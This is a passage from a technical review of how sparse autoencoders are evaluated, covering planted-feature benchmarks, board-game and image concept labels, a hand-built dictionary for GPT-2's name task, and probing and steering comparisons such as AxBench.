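| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The standard settings in this test were 16 latents for sparse probing and 10 for TPP and SCR.

Sparse probing did best, with a correlation of +0.87 on combinations. On single features, 16 latents make the task too easy, so almost every trained SAE scores above 0.99, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. This ceiling may come more from the artificial tasks than from the score, since a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B reached only 0.85 on the real version with five latents.

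At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with MCC. On the negative controls, the correlation was +0.42 at the same setting and +0.75 with 100 latents switched off. TPP therefore follows MCC more closely on features that the SAEs supposedly lack than on features they should have. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes the two kinds of features.

SCR performs reasonably well at its standard setting, but its correlation falls to −0.15 with 100 latents switched off and to −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tend to score worse. SCR also depends on how many examples its classifier sees per training step, which is unrelated to the SAE. In one run that included the controls and the oracle, the correlation with MCC was 0.79 for batches of 16 and 0.54 for batches of 64.

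With 35 SAEs, an observed correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but SCR's change of sign is much too large to be due to chance.

### Two kinds of planted truth

Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, because the two measure different aspects of an SAE. This criterion is too lenient, because MCC and F1 respond differently to L0. For four of the five designs, F1 falls steadily as L0 rises, while MCC rises gently or levels off. A score equal to L0 could therefore pass, much as the Ratkowsky–Lance clustering index did well by tracking the number of clusters. TPP with 500 latents switched off has the pattern we would expect from such a score: it correlates at +0.60 with MCC and −0.49 with F1.

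The result for sparse probing on combinations is more convincing because the correlation is positive with both. Comparing different designs at the same L0 would be an even better test, but each comparison would include only five SAEs.

Measures that compare latents with planted features can also be flawed. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines a version of MCC that compares the values of latents and true factors instead of their directions. Suppose two latents mix two factors, with values $z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2$ and $\tfrac12 z_1 + z_2$. If the factors are independent and have equal variance, this MCC is 0.89. If the factors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises to 0.98, although the latents mix them just as much. The MCC in SynthSAEBench compares directions, so it doesn't have this problem. F1 is more vulnerable, because a latent that fires on all dogs will look like a good "labrador" latent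 if most of the dogs in the data are labradors.

### The oracle test

The strongest evidence against SCR is that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect oracle at the standard setting. The oracle has a latent for every feature in the SCR tasks, so missing features can't explain its low score.

This is probably because SCR switches off a fixed number of latents. In the oracle, a spurious attribute that consists of one feature occupies one latent, and the features above it in its tree occupy at most three more. Switching off ten latents therefore also removes at least six that the classifier may need for its real task. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents doesn't have this problem. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as more latents are switched off. If so, a version of SCR that switches off whichever number of latents works best for each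 SAE might still work.

An oracle is a good test for any score because it doesn't require a large collection of SAEs or a choice between MCC and F1. But a score could rank the oracle first and still rank ordinary SAEs badly.

### Scores that can't take the test

These planted features can't test autointerp or RAVEL, because they have no meaning in words and don't come from a language model. The closest substitute is to damage a real SAE and see whether its score falls. When Chanin replaced the weights of a Gemma 2 2B SAE with random ones and kept L0 the same, its autointerp score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. This shows that autointerp can detect a ruined encoder, but we don't know whether it ranks reasonable dictionaries correctly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that structural shortcuts in the evaluation data could inflate these scores.

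A partial check might be possible if an experimenter assigned a topic to each planted feature and wrote passages about the topics of the active features. Autointerp would then have something to describe, though the topics would be much tidier than what real latents respond to.

### Does failure on planted data carry over?

These results matter only if we can learn something about language models from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that we can, because SynthSAEBench is a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the planted data fit that description exactly. If a method fails even there, we can't expect it to work on a language model, which may fit the description only roughly. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about their own, simpler data, in which features fire independently. Three of the four SAE designs still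 failed on these data, so the researchers think more realistic data would only be harder.

Likewise, if a score such as SCR misjudges SAEs when the features are simple directions, we have little reason to trust it when the features might not be.

This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the planted data are no harder than real activations in any other respect. That may not hold for how much the features overlap. By my calculation, a typical feature in the data of Korznikov and colleagues has a cosine of about 0.37 with its closest neighbour, because 3,200 features share only 100 dimensions. In SynthSAEBench, the figure is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it would be below 0.1 even for ten trillion random directions in a model with 6,000 dimensions. Large models may therefore have less overlap than either data set.

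Results for BatchTopK suggest that overlap matters a lot. On the simpler data, BatchTopK recovered three of 3,200 features. On SynthSAEBench, which adds correlations and hierarchies, Chanin's BatchTopK SAEs all had an MCC above 0.55, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. The recovery measures and training settings differed, but the more realistic data don't seem to have been harder.

Real features could also overlap *more* than random directions do. A network may well store "labrador" and "poodle" in similar directions because it treats them similarly. Nobody knows how much features typically overlap in a language model, so we can't say whether planted features are easier to recover than real ones. If a score fails on planted data, that is a good reason to doubt it, but it could still do better on real features.

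### How much depends on the settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right settings for the number of features, their overlap, their correlations or their hierarchy. To see how much such choices matter, Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the data, with five new SAEs for each. These are the correlations with MCC at the standard settings:

| Planted data | SCR | Sparse probing, one feature |
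|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Features fire half as often | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +1.00 |
| Strengths vary more | +0.90 | +0.90 |

Chanin treats SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 as a sign that it is unreliable, and argues that the random choice of tasks can't explain it, but the choice of SAEs might. If the true correlation were 0.65 in every version, a sample of five SAEs would still show −0.10 or lower about one time in ten, by a rough calculation, and having three samples makes at least one such result more likely. Sparse probing varies just as widely, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin excuses the 0.00 because MCC didn't rise or fall steadily with L0 in that version, but doesn't consider whether something similar affected SCR.

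The table is therefore weak evidence against SCR in particular, and better evidence that five SAEs are too few to grade any score. The sparse probing controls also changed when features fired more often. Across panels that included the damaged SAEs and the oracle, the correlation for single features outside the dictionary rose from +0.23 on the original data to +0.73. Chanin suggests that probes can then detect the missing features through latents for related ones. So whether a task is a fair negative control depends on firing rates, which nobody knows for a language model's features.

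### Does the benchmark behave like a language model?

A second argument for trusting the planted data is that SAEs behave similarly on them and on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear in both:

1. Matryoshka SAEs have better latents than other designs despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching pursuit SAEs have excellent reconstruction but poor latents.
3. SAE latents are worse at detecting concepts than probes trained on labels.
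4. Raising L0 improves recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

These matches are some evidence that the planted data is realistic, since data that produced none of these patterns would be hard to take seriously. But some of the matches are easy to get. Allowing more latents to fire usually increases both true and false positives, whatever the features are like, and probes trained on labels have an advantage over unsupervised latents on almost any data.

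The first pattern involves some circular reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on language models partly by using TPP and SCR. The planted data are supposed to be realistic because they agree with those results, but Chanin then uses the planted data to reject TPP and SCR. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because Matryoshka SAEs also led on RAVEL and absorption, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

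The patterns also depend on how the SAEs were trained. In the run by Korznikov and colleagues at an L0 of 20, Matryoshka came last on recovery and JumpReLU clearly beat BatchTopK. Two of the five patterns therefore disappeared, even though the planted features were the same.

Even five solid matches wouldn't guarantee that a sixth pattern would match. Researchers knew about these patterns before they built the benchmark, and they included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

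### Features that aren't single directions

The benchmark leaves out curvature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations for the days of the week form a loop in Llama 3.1 8B, and that activations for temperatures, ages and colours form smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests the model uses the shape, not just a separate direction for each day.

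Suppose an experimenter plants such a feature, with the seven days evenly spaced around a circle. An SAE could represent it in at least two reasonable ways:

| Dictionary for the circle | Latents | L0 | Rebuilds all seven days exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three directions, 120 degrees apart | 3 | about 2 | yes |
| One direction per day | 7 | 1 | yes |

The first dictionary uses fewer latents, while the second is sparser and easier to label. We can't tell which is better even though we know exactly what was planted, just as knowing how a data set arose didn't determine the true clusters in Hennig's example.

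MCC doesn't help, because it requires a list of true directions and a circle has no such list. If the experimenter lists the two axes of the plane, a dictionary with only two latents, one along each axis, gets a perfect MCC. But latents can't have negative strengths, so those two could reconstruct only a quarter of the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore use a different measure, which is how much of a shape a small group of latents can rebuild on its own. They planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. Small groups did best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the SAEs split each shape among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, they spread it over many redundant ones. In Llama, SAEs of five designs needed much larger groups than the shapes' dimensions would require.

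Curved features could also undermine the test's division between features inside and outside the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out that an SAE may lower its loss by using more and more latents to cover one curved feature instead of representing rarer features. In that case, 4,096 latents wouldn't correspond even roughly to the 4,096 most common features.

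The scores might also rank SAEs differently. Sparse probing with one latent, on a task like "is it Wednesday?", would favour the dictionary with one latent per day, while a score that rewarded compact groups would favour the one with three latents. Some apparent faults may also be harmless. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn different latents on different runs partly because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

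Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave curved features to future work and note that such features are hard to evaluate. SAEs also fail on straight features, but curvature could be another reason SAEs fail in language models.

### What planted truth can refute

The oracle is a counterexample to the claim that a better dictionary always gets a better SCR score when features are linear directions. A defender can still argue that SCR works on language models, but has to explain what makes language models different. The SAEs that explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered under a tenth of the features show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery.

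Success on planted features can't confirm a score in the same way. Sparse probing's +0.87 applies to one set of planted features, one family of tasks and 35 SAEs. Chanin accepts that a score could pass every check and still be wrong on language models. Testing a score on many kinds of planted data would help, especially if some had curved features or much less overlap, but the tests would still cover only what someone had thought to plant.

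Planted data would be more persuasive if results on them led to new predictions about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building data from several theories of how networks store features, then checking which makes SAEs train as they do on real activations. They also found that overlap improves matching pursuit's reconstruction. Overlap should shrink as models get wider, so one prediction is that matching pursuit's advantage in reconstruction should shrink too. Researchers could check this by training both kinds of SAE on small and large models from the same family, without knowing the models' true features.

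## Labelled concepts and practical tasks as partial ground truth

Researchers can't plant features in an existing network, but they sometimes know part of what it represents. A model that predicts legal chess moves has to keep track of the pieces, for example, and a model that recognises birds probably registers their colours. Labels for such concepts are only a partial ground truth, because they show when a concept is present in the input but not whether the network stores it as one direction, as several, or at all.

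### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with small language models trained on chess and Othello transcripts. The transcripts list only moves, not board positions. But linear probes trained on the models' activations can identify what is on almost every square, so the activations contain this information for an SAE to find.

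A program can work out the board after every move, so the labels cost nothing. In chess there are 768 of them, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The paper has two scores:

- Coverage finds the latent with the best F1 for each label and averages these F1 values.
- Board reconstruction collects the latents that are at least 95 percent precise for some label. On new games, it predicts that a label applies whenever one of its latents fires, and it reports the F1 of the predicted boards.

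These are the best results for each method:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because coverage penalises concepts that are split across latents. Suppose ten latents fire only when there is a knight on f3, but each covers a different tenth of those positions. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. Board reconstruction can use all ten latents, which together identify the knight every time. The chess results therefore suggest that SAEs capture most of the board but spread it across specialised latents.

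Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 latents also improved both board scores, coverage and reconstruction, but barely changed the unsupervised scores, L0 and recovered loss. The two kinds of score otherwise agreed. The SAEs with the best board scores lay near the bend in the sparsity–reconstruction curve, where researchers usually look for good SAEs.

Even in chess, the labels have to match how the network represents the board. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually distinguish "my pieces" from "your pieces", relative to the player about to move, instead of white from black. A perfect latent for "my piece on f3" would therefore score poorly against the label "white piece on f3". If both colours occupy the square equally often, half of the latent's firings would be on black pieces and it would miss half of the white ones, for an F1 of 0.5. The researchers avoided this problem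 by using only positions where White moves next. They knew to do this because earlier work had discovered how the network represents pieces, but for most concepts in a language model the representation is still unknown.

Results on board games may not carry over to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model's features are much denser than a language model's, and fire more often as the board fills up. This difference is important because sparsity is the main assumption behind SAEs.

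### A hand-built dictionary for one task

GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already found that it does this by using some parts of the network to detect the repeated name and others to copy the remaining one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used this knowledge to build a dictionary by hand.

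They describe each prompt by the answer, the repeated name and the order of the two names. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{answer: Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated: John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

To change the answer to Mike, they subtract Mary's direction and add Mike's. They then check whether the model makes the same prediction as when they insert the real activation from a prompt about Mike. The predictions matched more than 80 percent of the time for the answer and the order of the names.

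This shows how well a dictionary can do on the task, though it doesn't prove that the hand-built directions are the ones the network uses. To avoid penalising SAEs that divide the information into different features, the comparison does not depend on what their latents mean. A search picks the few latents to remove or add that bring the activation closest to the one from the Mike prompt.

The first SAEs did poorly. Those trained on web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task's own prompts with random, frozen decoders. Makelov then trained better SAEs on those prompts (*SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, 2024). With Gated SAEs, editing just two latents nearly matched the hand-built dictionary. In the final 2025 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues describe Gated and TopK SAEs as competitive with the hand-built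 features.

The Gated result is somewhat inflated, because Makelov chose training settings and checkpoints by how close the edited activations came to their targets. The TopK result is more convincing, because Makelov fixed the number of active latents at three, to match the three parts of the hand-built description, and TopK still beat Gated SAEs in most cases. But these SAEs were trained on 20,000 prompts of a single form, so their success is weak evidence about general-purpose dictionaries.

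Makelov's follow-up also used the task to test the unsupervised scores. Across 56 versions of the SAE at each location, low L0 predicted successful edits better than recovered task performance did. The test partly favours low L0, because changing two latents has a larger effect on an activation that uses only three than on one that uses fifty. The Gated SAEs edited better than the standard SAEs, although their latents were slightly less similar to the hand-built directions, so matching the supposed truth more closely does not always give better control over a network.

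SAEs can also miss a concept that the network uses. At one location in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs reliably learned latents for the answer but few for the repeated name, although removing either changed the model's output about equally. The vectors for the answer were slightly longer. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names.

### Birds and everyday objects

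Annotated photographs provide labels for image models. Klotz and colleagues used 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of everyday objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

Their matching score pairs each attribute with up to three latents and counts the attribute as detected if any of them fires. This works well for a concept that an SAE has split. In the earlier animal example, the latents for "animal except dog" and "dog" together detect every animal, so the F1 for "animal" rises from 0.75 to 1. The score therefore can't reveal feature absorption, a drawback for anyone who wants to use one latent at a time.

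The rule works less well for concepts that need two latents at once. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with the example of a striped belly, where one latent might respond to stripes and another to the belly. But if either latent is enough, a striped wing also counts as a striped belly.

Their other score measures whether the matched latents respond correctly when an image generator changes one attribute of a bird or removes one kind of object from a scene. Good edits were hard to make, and people rejected 36 percent of the object edits that had passed an automatic check.

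In the controls described earlier, only these two scores consistently separated trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. MonoSemanticity and CKNNA failed, as did the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), though only on birds. FMS trains a predictor to link latents to labelled attributes, so a score can use labels and still fail a basic control.

The two scores that passed often ranked trained SAEs differently. On birds with CLIP, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 latents, but their latents responded less reliably to the edited images. On objects, the correlation between the two scores was near zero, and it became negative when each label could have only one latent. Matryoshka SAEs led on most of the task scores in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench, but they generally did worse than other designs on the edited object images with CLIP.

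A latent can match a label by responding to something that usually accompanies the concept. The latent matched to "sports ball" fired strongly on four tennis photographs, one of which had no visible ball. In another case, the labels were too specific. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds that were orange underneath. They may be good latents for "orange", which the annotators recorded only for particular body parts.

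### Detecting concepts

Another test is whether a dictionary helps people do something they already want to do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, the same ones sae-probes uses, and compared classifiers trained on 16 or 128 latents with classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

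They measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then chose again with SAE probes among the options. The second time, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

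One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On French translations, the latent's AUC was only 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent may represent a real feature, the English phrase, but the task was about a different concept.

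How often SAE probes won depended heavily on the baseline. Probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks. When the probes could use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, they beat the baselines 19.6 percent of the time on a sample of 60 tasks, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

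*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, March 2025) describes a similar test on a safety problem by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team trained probes to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. They hoped a probe built on a few meaningful latents would be less easily misled by accidental patterns. But ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and probes built on SAE latents did worse. The team gave SAE research a lower priority and became less confident in the argument that had led them to expect an advantage.

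### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means making a model bring a concept into its answers. It took 500 concepts per task from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

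| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means simply subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. It beat the SAEs on both tasks.

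The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Using labelled examples to choose a latent, instead of relying on its description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The descriptions therefore account for much of the poor detection result, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. But 0.917 is still unimpressive, because a classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from the network, reached 0.914.

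The table also shows that success on one task can be a poor predictor of success on another. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but did worse than SAEs at steering. Choosing latents by how well they detected a concept didn't improve steering.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported a more favourable result for SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They treated each latent as a detector for each tag, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag per site, and steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents. On several sites, the steering scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting.

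This shows that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested. But the comparison with LoRA is too generous to the latents, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler concepts, and LoRA might have too. Selection also helped, since the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't choose the 50 concepts that work best.

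### Is usefulness enough?

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really improve our understanding of networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls for measurable improvements on real-world tasks that matter, and allows that future SAEs may achieve them. Von Luxburg and colleagues made the same argument from purpose about clustering. One advantage of such tasks is that a strong baseline provides a natural pass mark, which L0 and explained variance lack.

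This standard is enough for someone who wants to detect or steer a known concept. If difference in means does that better and with less compute, it doesn't matter to them whether the SAE's latents are the network's true features.

The standard is less suited to judging whether a dictionary is correct, because a correct dictionary might fail it. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. A classifier trained on labels can use any pattern in the activations that helps with the task, whereas a probe on a few latents can use only what those latents capture. They suggest studying probes on board-game models, where researchers know more about the features. If probes built on the true board properties also failed to beat logistic regression, the negative results would be weak evidence about the quality of SAEs.

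These comparisons also leave out the main reason for training a dictionary without labels, which is to find concepts that nobody thought to label. Wu and colleagues note that supervised methods such as difference in means require the concept to be specified in advance.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind by looking at latents. In a data set of human and AI writing, a latent that fired mainly on punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for bad grammar often failed to match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. They showed that logistic regression could have revealed both problems, and they count this against SAEs. That may be too harsh, because a flaw is easier to find with a second method when you already know what the flaw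 is. A fairer test would give some researchers an SAE and others only the baselines, and count how many hidden flaws each group found.

Usefulness can also be a good standard for discovery, as long as someone can check each discovery afterwards. A latent that points to a real flaw in a data set is useful even if it is badly absorbed or appears in only one training run.

Such a test can't measure how much the dictionary missed, and an auditor needs to know that before taking a missing latent to mean that the model lacks the concept. With GPT-2's repeated names, the researchers noticed the gap only because they already knew which names to look for.
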